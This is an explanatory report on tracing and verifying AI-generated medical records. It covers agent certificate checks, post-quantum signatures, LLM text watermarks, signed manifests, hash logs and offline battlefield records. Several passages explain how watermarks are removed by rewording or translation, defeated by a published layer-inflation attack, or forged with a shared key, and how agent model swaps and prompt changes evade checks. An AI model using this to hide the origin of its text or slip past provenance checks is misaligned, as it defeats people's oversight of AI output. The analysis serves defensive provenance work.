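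In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) propose a system for AI agents that deal with other organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents. Before an agent acts, software compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt hash with approved versions. Rules limit what the agent may do, and a signed log records its actions.

The tests used a simulated group of eight organisations, each with agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. Switching on the four sets of blocking checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% across 14 kinds of attack. The agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with the checks (92% of the time) as without them (91%). The checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

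In a test of model identity, someone secretly replaced an agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the checks, nothing stopped the swap in any of 75 trials, because GPT-3.5 Turbo did the agent's job; with them, the software stopped it every time. The checks also raised the share of system prompt changes that were stopped from 27% to 100%.

But the 100% comes from a simulation that runs in a single process on one computer, where the checking software already has access to the model's true identity. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their checks are "simple comparisons and hashes", "not signed reports". They add that a signature would be pointless in the simulation because no untrusted party produces the measurements. That is correct, but Portsmouth's whole difficulty is that its information about the model comes from an untrusted party, the vendor.

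The timings also show that the model check does very little. It took 0.2 microseconds, compared with 151 microseconds for checking the agent's identity and certificate. Several of the agents ran on models whose weights are not public, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the software cannot have hashed the weights and can only have checked which model the system was set up to call.

Nguyen and Husain also released a separate software package in which a calling agent sends a signed report of its model, tools and prompt to the organisation it contacts. This is closer to what the Ohio hospital would need, but the agent's host writes the report, so a dishonest host could falsify it. The published results do not come from this package. Neither version uses trusted hardware, though Nguyen and Husain suggest adding it to strengthen the approach.

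The log may be the most useful part for a hospital. Each entry records the agent and the model that acted and includes a hash of the previous entry, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. A hospital with such a log could list every action taken under a faulty release. The log does not yet include a hash of the agent's output, so the hospital could not use it to match an entry to a particular note. Nor could the hospital tell from the log whether someone had deleted the most recent entries.

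### Signatures that have to last 60 years

Doctors may still be reading a 22-year-old sailor's chart in the 2080s. No signature method in common use has lasted that long. RSA is less than 50 years old, and its shorter keys are already unsafe.

The toy key from the morphine note shows why. Its public half was 3 and 33. Anyone who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then look for a number that, when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. That gives 7, the clinic's private key. Real keys use a much larger number in place of 33, and they are safe only as long as nobody can split it into its two factors.

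NIST stopped approving 1024-bit RSA keys for new signatures at the end of 2013, but documents that hospitals signed with them still exist. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in such keys, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring the keys in bulk. Both findings concern 1024-bit keys, not longer ones such as those TEFCA's method requires. But a large enough quantum computer could break the longer keys too, as well as Ed25519 and ECDSA, the methods that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva list for signing provenance records.

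NIST has approved signature methods that should resist quantum computers. The main one, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about such problems, found by an internal Claude model and checked by computer. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem where one method takes 2 to the power of 1,000 steps, a number with 302 digits, a typical quasi-polynomial method takes a number of steps with about 30 digits.

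In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the algorithm does not break ML-DSA but expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. On 3 December, NIST said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

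That is reassuring enough for a message that matters for an hour, but the panel expects further progress, which is a reason to avoid depending on one method for a medical record. Portsmouth could sign each note twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a NIST standard based on hash functions rather than lattices, so that a forger would have to break both. A mid-strength ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature 7,856, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Both signatures on a billion records would fill about 11 terabytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle.

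The chip maker builds the method for signing attestation reports into the processor, so the hospital cannot choose it. The hospital can add its own post-quantum signature to each report as it arrives.

An archive can also extend the life of an old signature by renewing it. Suppose Portsmouth signs the sailor's note with RSA in 2026. In 2030 the archive bundles the note, the signature and the certificates with the date, and signs the bundle with ML-DSA. In 2045 it signs the bundle again with whatever has replaced ML-DSA. Someone who learns to forge RSA signatures in 2040 can make a false note dated 2026, but cannot forge the archive's 2030 signature for it. This works only if the archive renews each signature before the old method fails. The Ohio hospital would have to do the same for its copy or fetch the renewed bundle.

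Renewal preserves the evidence but cannot improve it. The report for the note of 9 June dates from three months before the researchers disclosed DDRop. Its signature is still valid, but if the scribe's server used Intel TDX, an investigator would now also want to know who could have opened the server that morning.

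## Tracing the origin of generated text through several systems

An archive can preserve the scribe's signed record for 60 years, but an investigator still has to know which record to fetch, and that is harder once other software has rewritten the note. Suppose the sailor moves to Spain and needs knee surgery. A language model at Veterans Affairs, here called the summariser, condenses the Portsmouth note and repeats its false report of a penicillin allergy. A clinic in Cádiz uses another model, the translator, to put the summary into Spanish. A physician there pastes two sentences into a referral, and the surgeon's hospital receives "Dolor en la rodilla derecha desde hace dos semanas. Alergia a la penicilina (urticaria)."

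The military's scribe made the mistake but did not write any of those words. The physician copied the text without any FHIR label, and the hospital cannot fingerprint the models because it has access only to the two sentences. Some developers now watermark generated text with a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can recognise. Unlike a label or a certificate, a watermark is in the choice of words, so it can survive copying.

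### How a green list marks text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the scheme from which much later work starts. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The watermark adds three steps before the model chooses:

1. The software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
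2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same two lists.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.

A bonus of 2 makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. Suppose the model has written "Patient" and is equally likely to write "reports" or "states" next. If only "states" is green, the bonus raises its chance to 88%. After "Patient denies chest", though, the model may give "pain" a 99.9% chance. Even if "pain" is red and every alternative is green, the model still writes "pain" more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore changes the text most where several words would do about equally well.

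The detector does not need the model. It recreates the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens in the passage, T is the total number of tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked passage would contain γT green tokens on average. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of green tokens in an unmarked passage usually varies by chance. So z is how many standard deviations G is above the average.

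Suppose the scribe's note has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and 100 of the note's tokens are green. An unmarked note would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an unmarked passage would exceed about 3 times in 100,000. If people had written all the records on a network that exchanges 2.7 million a day, that threshold would still produce about 80 false alarms a day.

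In one test, with half the vocabulary green, the detector found 98.4% of 200-token passages that a fairly small model had written in response to news-like prompts. Most of the passages it missed were predictable, and in many of them the model had repeated human text from memory.

### Summaries, fragments and standard phrases

Suppose the summariser keeps 60 of the note's tokens in unbroken runs and adds 140 of its own, without a watermark. The runs matter because each green list depends on the token before it, so a token whose predecessor has changed is green only by chance. Half of the 60 kept tokens and a quarter of the 140 new ones are green, for a total of 30 + 35 = 65. This lowers z to about 2.4. About one unmarked passage in 140 scores that high, which is too many for the hospital to conclude anything.

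If the 60 tokens were consecutive and the detector examined only them, z would be about 4.5. But a 60-token run could start at any of 141 places in the summary, and each place is another chance for an unmarked passage to score high by luck. To allow for this, a conservative threshold would be about 5.

Watermarks are also hard to detect in short fragments. If half the tokens are green, a passage needs 48 tokens in total to reach a z of 4, and two pasted sentences totaling 40 tokens score only 3.7. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the general condition for green-list schemes: the text must contain a long enough stretch that is close to something the marked model wrote.

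Translation replaces every word, which removes the scribe's and the summariser's marks. If the translator adds its own mark and the physician pastes enough text, the surgeon's hospital will correctly detect that mark. But the translator copied the allergy faithfully, and the hospital cannot use its mark to trace where the summary came from.

Small edits do much less damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analyzed a 1,000-token text under a stricter version of the scheme, where half the vocabulary is green and the model never writes a red token. Someone who knew the lists and changed 200 tokens to weaken the watermark as much as possible would still leave a z-score of 6.3. Removing the watermark requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens. This was laborious for a person in 2023, but any capable language model can now reword a whole note in seconds, and clinics have innocent reasons to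 ask for that.

A clinical note may also carry a weak mark from the start, because drug names, doses and phrases such as "no acute distress" leave the model little choice. If standard phrases determine 140 of the note's 200 tokens, and half of the other 60 are green, the numbers are the same as for the rewritten summary, so z is again about 2.4.

Standard phrases can also cause false alarms. A doctor might write "denies chest pain, denies fever, denies cough", and the detector would score each repeated pair of tokens the same way every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated pair only once, which fixes repetition within a note but not in a template that thousands of notes share. If the template contains many green tokens, every note that uses it starts with a high score, and one clinic could produce hundreds of false alarms.

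### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text is the best-documented watermark in everyday use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it picks each token through a knockout tournament.

Suppose the model is choosing the word after "Patient". It draws four candidates according to its usual probabilities and gets "reports", "states", "reports" and "describes". A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each round. The first round pairs each "reports" with one of the other words. "Reports" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, so "states" and "describes" advance. In the final round, "describes" scores 1 and "states" scores 0, so the model writes "describes". Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A detector with the key recalculates the scores for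 every word in a text and averages them. Marked text should have a higher average than unmarked text.

Candidate words are drawn from the model's probabilities, and the winning words change with the context. With two candidates in each match, every word therefore appears as often, on average, as it would without the watermark. Matches with more candidates make the watermark easier to detect but distort the model's word choices.

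Google tested the watermarking system on live traffic, collecting users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found no loss of quality. This is strong evidence that ordinary users were just as satisfied with watermarked responses, but people rating a chatbot's answers seldom check them for medical errors such as a wrong dose.

Tests on medical text are less reassuring. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) reports tests of five watermarks on two medical benchmarks, using automated judges that the researchers checked against clinical experts. In the worst case, fabricated medical entities rose by 39.2 percentage points. Not every watermark necessarily has this effect, but a hospital should repeat its accuracy tests after a vendor switches one on. *Factuality Beyond Coherence* (2025) includes a method called SWEET, which marks a token only where several tokens are likely to come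 next. This should help protect drug names, but it leaves fewer tokens to mark in a formulaic note.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text works less well on short or predictable text. They add that larger, more advanced models tend to make more predictable word choices, so their output may be harder to watermark. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang found a weakness in the averaging step and designed an attack that defeats it. The attack may not work on detectors that use other scoring methods.

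### Genuine marks on misleading text

A digital signature on the morphine note fails if anyone changes a single character. Developers design watermarks to survive small changes, so a watermark can remain detectable after a dangerous one, such as an altered dose. In the green-list scheme, changing one token can reduce G by at most two, because the changed token also determines the next token's list. If someone altered a dose in the 200-token note, z would fall from 8.2 to no less than 7.8. The detector would still correctly report that a marked model had written the passage, but it would not reveal that the dose was wrong.

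Text written by a person can also end up with a genuine AI watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that staff who use Claude to clean up or translate a press release could add a watermark to it. A malicious colleague could add one to a doctor's note by having a model reword it, and anyone who took the watermark as proof that the doctor had not written the note would be wrong.

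Someone forging a mark without the model must know the pattern. The green-list scheme, unlike a digital signature, uses the same key for marking and checking text, so anyone who can recreate the lists to check a note can also write one that passes. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the key private, and if they do, hospitals depend on them for every check.

### Who can run the detector

Newer Claude models use a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic first applied the mark to models launched on or after 2 August 2026 and has since extended it to many older ones. The scribe drafted the sailor's note on 9 June, so the draft would have no mark even if the scribe ran on Claude.

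The watermark may also be unreliable for six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, if a customer changes the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is (Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). A scribe vendor might well lower the temperature to make its notes more consistent, without realising that this could weaken the watermark.

Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview, to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to some companies that have to check their own output. A hospital that only receives notes is not an obvious candidate for access. The detector also indicates only whether Claude was probably involved. Other developers would have different keys, so the surgeon's hospital would have to try each key.

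An outsider without the key is unlikely to be able to establish whether a model's text is watermarked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks a model to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, and looks for preferences that change with the number. It detected no watermark in any of ten set-ups. Desyatirikov found a possible reason in experiments on an open model. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the words before it have already appeared. When he made the open model count its instructions as text that had already appeared, the watermark still worked but the test could not detect it.

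Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble the number itself. Fable's preferences now shifted by up to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals clustered on certain numbers, which broke a condition he had set in advance, so he called the result inconclusive. An open model without a watermark also shifted by 0.59. When Anthropic later watermarked the two Claude models, one of them shifted as much as Fable without refusing anything, so a watermark is probably the explanation. He needed thousands of chosen questions to get that far, while the surgeon's hospital has only two sentences to examine and can't request more.

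### What European law requires

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act, but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. The Act requires developers to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

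The Code requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). The referral's two sentences are far shorter. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) also contain several exemptions that matter for medical records. The table applies them to the sailor's chain as if all of it had run in Europe.

| Step | Would the output need a mark? |
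|---|---|
| The scribe transcribes the visit | No, transcriptions are exempt |
| The scribe drafts a note from the transcript | Probably, because summaries need one |
| The summariser condenses the note | Yes, unless only other software will read the result |
| The translator puts the summary into Spanish | No, although Claude marks its translations anyway |
| A model converts the diagnosis into a billing code | No, short strings of letters and numbers are exempt |
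| The physician pastes two sentences | No, because no AI system produces anything new |

The exemption for text that only software reads makes sense for an anti-spam signal, but in a hospital it could hide a step in how a text was produced. If the summariser's output went straight to the translator, nobody would have to mark the summary, even though its errors would reach the surgeon. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a scribe built for a European army's hospitals might never mark its output.

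Checking should get easier because signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a common interface that passes each query to the right detector. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, a detector can issue its result with a digital signature, a hash and the time. A hospital could file that result in the patient's chart. But developers may restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable (PPC Land (2026)). The Code requires developers to delete submitted text immediately after the check, though a hospital would still have to send part of a patient's record to an outside company.

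The Commission would prefer detectors that run on the user's device and work in isolated networks, which would suit a military hospital. This is difficult with a secret-key watermark because every copy of the detector would have to contain the key or a protected form of it, and anyone who extracted it could forge watermarks.

### Detectors that use no watermark

Other detectors look for habits of style. They need no key and can examine text from any model, including the many that have no watermark. Anthropic mentions Pangram as an example and lists habits that this kind of software might detect, such as overusing the word "quietly". Clinical notes offer fewer of these clues because their clipped phrases are much the same whoever writes them.

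Dathathri and colleagues describe these detectors' performance as inconsistent. The detectors do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on, so good results on essays would not show that a detector works on clinic notes. They may also wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often, who could include most of the doctors at a hospital in Cádiz that sends English notes to an American base. Information Age reported that OpenAI shelved its own detector in 2023 because of low accuracy. Newer detectors may be better, but the models whose text they have to recognise have improved too.

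Even a very good detector would be of limited use here. Suppose it catches 99% of generated notes and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. As Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain, a positive result from such a test is 99 times as likely for a true case as for a false one. If AI drafts 80% of a clinic's notes, a flag raises the probability that AI drafted a particular note from 80% to about 99.7%. The receiving hospital could already have guessed that AI drafted the note, and it still would not know which model did.

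The difference between doctors' and scribes' writing also sets a mathematical limit on how well any rule can tell them apart. Suppose human doctors open a knee note with "Pt c/o pain" 50% of the time, "Patient reports pain" 40% of the time and "Patient states" 10% of the time, while a scribe uses the same openings 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Flagging "Patient reports pain" catches 60% of the scribe's notes and wrongly flags 40% of the doctors', a gap of 20 percentage points. No rule based on these openings can achieve a wider gap, because this is the only opening the scribe uses more often than the doctors do.

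The share of generated notes that a detector catches can exceed the share of human notes it wrongly flags by no more than the statistical difference between the two kinds of writing. If that difference fell to 10 percentage points, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate could catch at most 11% of generated notes. Longer notes are easier to classify because small differences add up over many sentences. But VA clinicians have asked for drafts in their own voice, and making drafts sound more like them reduces the difference. A watermark avoids this limit because its key creates a difference that does not depend on style.

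### Signed manifests for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording a file's history in a signed manifest. The manifest lists the file's origin, the edits since then and who signed for each step. A simplified one for the Spanish summary might contain:

```
file hash:    19bd...
action:       translated
made from:    e854...
software:     Example Translator 2.1
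signed by:    Cádiz clinic
```

The surgeon's hospital would check the hash and the signature, as with the morphine note. The manifest would give the hospital much more information than a watermark could, including the hash of the English summary that the translator worked from.

But the manifest has to reach the hospital. An image or PDF file can contain one, but plain text is only a sequence of characters, so the clinic would have to store the manifest separately or encode it in invisible characters. If the clinic stores it in a database under the text's hash, changing one comma produces a different hash and the search fails. Invisible characters can be copied with the text, but many programs remove them, and the physician would miss them by copying only two sentences from the middle.

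The European Code lets developers rely on the watermark alone for free-form text, because such text cannot carry metadata. Anthropic attaches manifests to files such as images, and warns that converting, re-saving or screenshotting a file can remove them. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva tested provenance and watermarking on 12,000 generated images, audio clips and videos, but no text, so their detection rates cannot be applied to clinic notes.

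### Logs that link each output to its inputs

A log can hold the same facts without having to travel inside the text. Each organisation records a hash of what went into its system and a hash of what came out:

| Who did the work | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth's scribe | Recording b3d9 | Draft 0a6f |
| Portsmouth's doctor | Draft 0a6f | Signed note 7c21 |
| VA's summariser | Signed note 7c21 | Summary e854 |
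| The clinic's translator | Summary e854 | Spanish summary 19bd |
| The clinic's physician | Spanish summary 19bd | Referral a0f3 |

An investigator starts from the referral's entry and looks up its input, 19bd, which is the translator's output. The translator's input is the summariser's output, and so on back to the scribe's draft. The hashes connect the documents but do not contain their text, so the investigator also needs the stored copies. Reading them in order would show that the penicillin allergy was already in the draft, but it would not show what the sailor had said, because the recording is gone.

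One careless organisation can break the chain. For it to hold, each of them has to do the following:

- Log the work when it happens, with the model's version, and sign the entry.
- List every input. A summariser may read twelve notes, and the false allergy might be in any of them.
- Store the exact text behind each hash, or use an agreed layout.
- Send the entry's identifier with the text, so that the next organisation knows where to ask.
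- Keep the log and the stored text for as long as anyone may use the record, and answer questions from outside.

The step where the physician pastes the text is the hardest to record, because most programs do not save where pasted text came from. The clinic's record system could save the source whenever someone copies from one of its own documents, but not when they copy from a browser.

The hashes need protection because identical text always produces the same hash. Anyone who saw the log could hash common medical phrases, such as "Allergies: penicillin", and look for matches. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing prevents this, as long as the organisation stores the number with the text and reveals it only to people who may read the record.

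Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, built part of such a system for agents that look things up in an organisation's documents. It keeps a chain of hashes for every version of a document, and a log of which version an agent read. In one experiment, they repeated identical searches on 1,060 documents. A common kind of search, which matches similar meanings instead of words, returned a different set of documents for 80% of the queries. An investigator therefore cannot reliably find out what an agent read in June by running the search again in December, so someone has to record it at the time.

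Sulpovar works for PromptOwl, an AI company, and that experiment used synthetic documents. ContextNest also does not yet cover exchange between separate document stores, which the sailor's chain requires because it runs through three organisations.

### When more than one model is at fault

The document where an error first appears does not always show which model caused it. Suppose the scribe had written "Penicillin: hives (brother)" under allergies, and the summariser had shortened it to "Penicillin: hives". The false statement would first appear in the summary, but both models would have contributed to it. The scribe would have put a relative's allergy in a misleading place, and the summariser would have dropped the word in brackets when it should have kept it.

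An investigator could test this by running the summariser 20 times on a corrected note that lists the brother's allergy under family history. Several runs are necessary because a model can produce different text from the same input. If the error disappeared, the scribe's wording had contributed. The investigator could then give the original note to other summarisers. If they kept the word "brother", the VA's model had contributed too. The VA would need to have kept the version of the summariser it used in June. The tests could show that both models contributed to the error, but not how to divide the responsibility between their vendors.

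Hash logs also link whole documents rather than individual sentences. If the summariser read twelve notes, the log lists all twelve without showing which one mentioned penicillin. The summariser could cite a source for each statement, as some chart tools already do, but the citation would also be generated text, so software or a person would have to check that the cited note contains the statement.

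The record of who authorised each step is separate from the record of where the text came from. An agent could be authorised to read the sailor's chart but leave no record of which sentences it copied, or it could log every sentence without showing that anyone had allowed it to read the chart. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying authority that passes through several agents. OAuth handles a single handover well, but they rate longer chains and handovers between organisations as unsolved.

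### The case for relying on logs

Each rewrite of a text weakens the evidence of origin in its wording but does not affect a log entry. A log can also record the model version and the person who approved the text, which a watermark such as Claude's cannot. For medical records, where most of the organisations involved have contracts and legal duties, these advantages are a strong reason to focus on logging.

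The European Commission's guidelines do not require developers to keep a full history of a text. The final Code also makes logging and stored fingerprints optional, although the first draft required them "where necessary", according to Freshfields. Mondaq reports that an early version let developers rely on these measures where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and gave text as an example. The Code aims to help the public recognise AI content, and a mark on the final text may be enough for that, but it does not help a surgeon trace the source of a recorded allergy.

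Logs create privacy and security risks. Dathathri and colleagues object to a related method, in which a developer stores everything its model writes and searches it for matches, because it requires access to every user's conversations. Hospitals already store patients' notes, so keeping drafts is a smaller step, but a log that links the sailor's records across three organisations would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Each organisation could keep its own log and answer only specific questions, which is safer than one central database but slower.

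A log also covers only the systems whose owners take part. Suppose the physician in Cádiz asks a public chatbot to write a 400-token history and pastes it into the referral. The clinic's log would list the physician as the author. If the chatbot marks its text and the physician changes little, the developer's detector would have a fair chance of finding the mark. If it did, the clinic would learn that its log was missing an entry.

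## Casualty records made where the network drops

The clinic in Cádiz could contact another hospital about a gap in its log, but a medic treating a wounded soldier may have no working connection for hours. The medic's record therefore has to contain most of the evidence a hospital will later need to verify it.

### From the casualty card to the hospital

US medics record first treatment on the Tactical Combat Casualty Care card, DD Form 1380. BATDOK-J, an Android app, replaces paper charting and also monitors several patients' vital signs wirelessly. The *Joint Operational Medicine Information Systems Fact Sheet* (2026), from JOMIS, the Pentagon office responsible for field medical software, lists the systems used after BATDOK-J.

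| Where | System | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Point of injury and evacuation | BATDOK-J | Paper charts |
| Aid stations and forward surgical teams (Roles 1 and 2) | OpMed CDP | AHLTA-T and TC2 |
| Field hospitals (Role 3) | MHS GENESIS-Theater | AHLTA-T and TC2 |
| Data transfer at every level | OMDS | TMDS |

BATDOK can transfer a record without a network. Air Force Materiel Command describes medics simulating a transfer from BATDOK to OpMed CDP with a QR code. OpMed CDP connects to MHS GENESIS.

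Many medics don't have these tools yet. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, said medics still relied on "analog, paper-based" triage (DefenseScoop, *U.S. military trying to shed ‘paper-based’ triage systems*, 2026). A month earlier, the Army's surgeon general described BATDOK-J as spreading across the Army during 2026 (Izaguirre, *The Army Medical Enterprise*, 2026). The 101st Airborne Division had reported in April 2025 that the app had shortcomings on the Army's tactical network, and it took five months to get live data through. Medics used the app in Morocco in April 2026 (U.S. Army, *Digital medical tool enhances patient care during African Lion 26 in Morocco*).

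### AI tools still in trials

The AI scribe that the Defense Health Agency rolled out in 2026 is for hospitals and clinics. There is no public evidence that medics use AI to draft casualty records outside research and exercises.

About 75% of pre-hospital combat care goes unrecorded, according to *AI for Combat Care* from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The agency is running a $1 million contest for AI tools that document care and advise medics, with awards due in March 2027. A University of Maryland team used drones and Spot robots to win a separate DARPA triage contest (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

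The Army is testing cameras and sensors that would document treatment while the medic works. In *Candidate Passive Sensor Suite Technologies for Tactical Combat Casualty Care Environments*, Stoor-Burning, Gaudaen and colleagues compared three prototypes in simulated care. Only one camera produced usable video in full sun, indoor light and low light.

The software that interprets such video is also at an early stage. Little, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Performance Assessment Methodology and Evaluation Framework for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, gave developers data from 75 simulations and six months to build their algorithms. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a tool's detections that are right with the share of real events it detects. If medics applied ten chest seals and a tool reports ten, but only three of its reports are correct,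 its F1 is 0.3. In the preliminary results, the average F1 was 0.42 for spotting medical objects and 0.27 for locating injuries, and the best score for any procedure was 0.31, for chest seals.

*Temporal Scene Understanding for Real-time DD Form 1380 Support*, by Whirlow, Austin and colleagues, describes a tool that fills in the casualty card on a small local computer for the medic to review. Its accuracy was 37.7%, up from 25.3% with an earlier method. The sample output lists the procedure, its state, the location, the time and a confidence score of 92%, but not the model or its version. A doctor who saw that score beside an entry might trust the tool more than its overall accuracy justifies.

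AI-assisted triage sensors are closer to regular use. *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army’s Innovation Engine* (Hepburn, 2026) reports that six companies, chosen from 198 submissions, tested their sensors with soldiers in Poland in May 2026. As of June, the Army was still deciding which ones to adopt.

### What stops working offline

A disconnected device can still sign a record, and it can check someone else's signature if it has stored the right certificates. Other checks need a response from a remote server.

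A certificate authority revokes a certificate when, for example, someone steals the matching private key. DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon website, describes two ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A system can download a signed list of revoked certificates, or it can ask a server about one certificate. An offline system cannot ask the server, and its list is only as recent as its last download.

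Access tokens also expire. A ship's server that holds copies of the crew's records but issues no tokens of its own must either refuse a medic whose token has expired or accept a token that someone may have cancelled.

Attestation fails because a disconnected device never receives the key service's random number. The device can sign a report about its own software, but the hospital cannot tell from the report when the device made it.

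### The price of each workaround

Short-lived certificates don't need to be revoked, because they expire before news of a theft could spread. In *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024) define a marker that makes receiving systems skip the revocation check. They warn that skipping the check makes stolen keys harder to detect, and that a certificate that lasts too long gives an attacker time to use a stolen key.

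A disconnected device cannot renew its certificate, so the certificate needs a long lifetime. The Defense Innovation Unit wants its triage tool to work for at least 72 hours. If the certificate lasts 72 hours and an enemy captures the device after two, the enemy can sign records for another 70.

A device that loses its network connection can still check for revoked certificates if it has stored the revocation lists. A Pentagon security rule, copied in ATO Pathways' *The application, for PKI-based authentication, must implement a local cache*, requires applications to store revocation data for this purpose. But the lists from 49 certificate authorities total over 231 megabytes, according to *DoD PKI Management Help*, an undated page from DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. A radio link carrying 64 kilobits a second would need about eight hours to download them all, or ten minutes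 for one list of average size. DISA publishes new lists once a day, so a list downloaded in the morning will not include a device captured that afternoon.

The device can also sign the record, store it and forward it when a connection is available. The signature stays with the record through any number of relays, whereas an encrypted connection protects data only until it reaches the next machine. As with FHIR records, though, the systems along the way must keep the original file as well as their converted versions.

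The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes, so a mid-strength ML-DSA signature of 3,309 bytes does not fit in one. The app would have to show several codes or use an older signature method that a quantum computer could break. The raw evidence is much larger. Stoor-Burning and colleagues' prototypes recorded up to 0.24 gigabytes a minute, and an hour of recording at that rate would take three weeks to send over the same radio link. The video will therefore usually stay on the device, so an enemy who captures the device also gets the video.

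The remaining workaround is to let people keep working and reconcile the records later. The Indian Health Service does this at remote clinics, including one at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Its software stores clinicians' identities locally so they can see patients offline, then synchronises when the connection returns, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Shift Toward Automated Identity Management to Bolster Zero Trust*.

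By then clinicians have already acted on the data, so a late check can flag a bad entry but cannot undo a dose given because of it. Reconciling the records can also create errors. If the medic's device records 10 mg of morphine at 08:55 and an aid station records 10 mg at 09:00 based on the patient's account, software cannot determine whether the soldier had one dose or two.

### Two records at 18:00

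Suppose an AI tool on a medic's device drafts "Tourniquet, right leg, 08:52. Morphine 10 mg, 08:55." The medic accepts the draft, and the device signs it at 09:00. An enemy captures the device at 10:00. The unit reports the loss, and the authority revokes the certificate at 11:00.

At 18:00 the hospital receives two records for this soldier. The medic wrote Record A. The captor wrote Record B at 14:00, after setting the clock back so that the record would show 09:40. Record B adds "Severe allergy to ketamine", and ketamine is a common anaesthetic for the wounded.

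Both signatures are valid. The hospital can tell that the device's key signed both records and that nobody has changed either one since. It cannot tell from the signatures when the device made them or whether the medic approved them. The outcome depends on which rule the hospital uses:

| Rule | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject if the certificate is revoked now | Rejected | Rejected |
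| Accept if the stated time is before the capture | Accepted | Accepted |
| Accept if another trusted device confirmed the record before the capture | Accepted, if someone did | Unconfirmed |

The standard certificate check uses the first rule and tests whether the certificate is revoked "at the current time", in the wording quoted by Housley and colleagues. That works for a login, but it rejects genuine records along with forged ones. The second rule fails because the captor controls the clock.

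The third rule needs a trusted time, one from a source the captor does not control. Suppose the evacuation crew scans record A as a QR code at 09:15. The crew's device computes a hash of the record, adds the time and signs both. Nobody captured that device, so the hospital has good evidence that record A existed by 09:15. An ordinary clock is accurate enough if someone set it correctly that morning.

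Record B has no such receipt, but it could still be true, because the medic might have remembered the allergy after the helicopter left. The hospital also depends on the unit for the time of capture. If the medic last had the device at 09:20 and the unit found it missing at 10:30, the safe cut-off is 09:20.

The hospital knows even less about the AI. The device could include a hash of its model in record A, but the captor could copy that hash into record B. An attestation check at the base at 06:00 would show what software the device was running then, but not what it was running three hours later. The physical attacks described earlier also put the device's attestation key at risk once the captor has the hardware.

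### Certificates from allied forces

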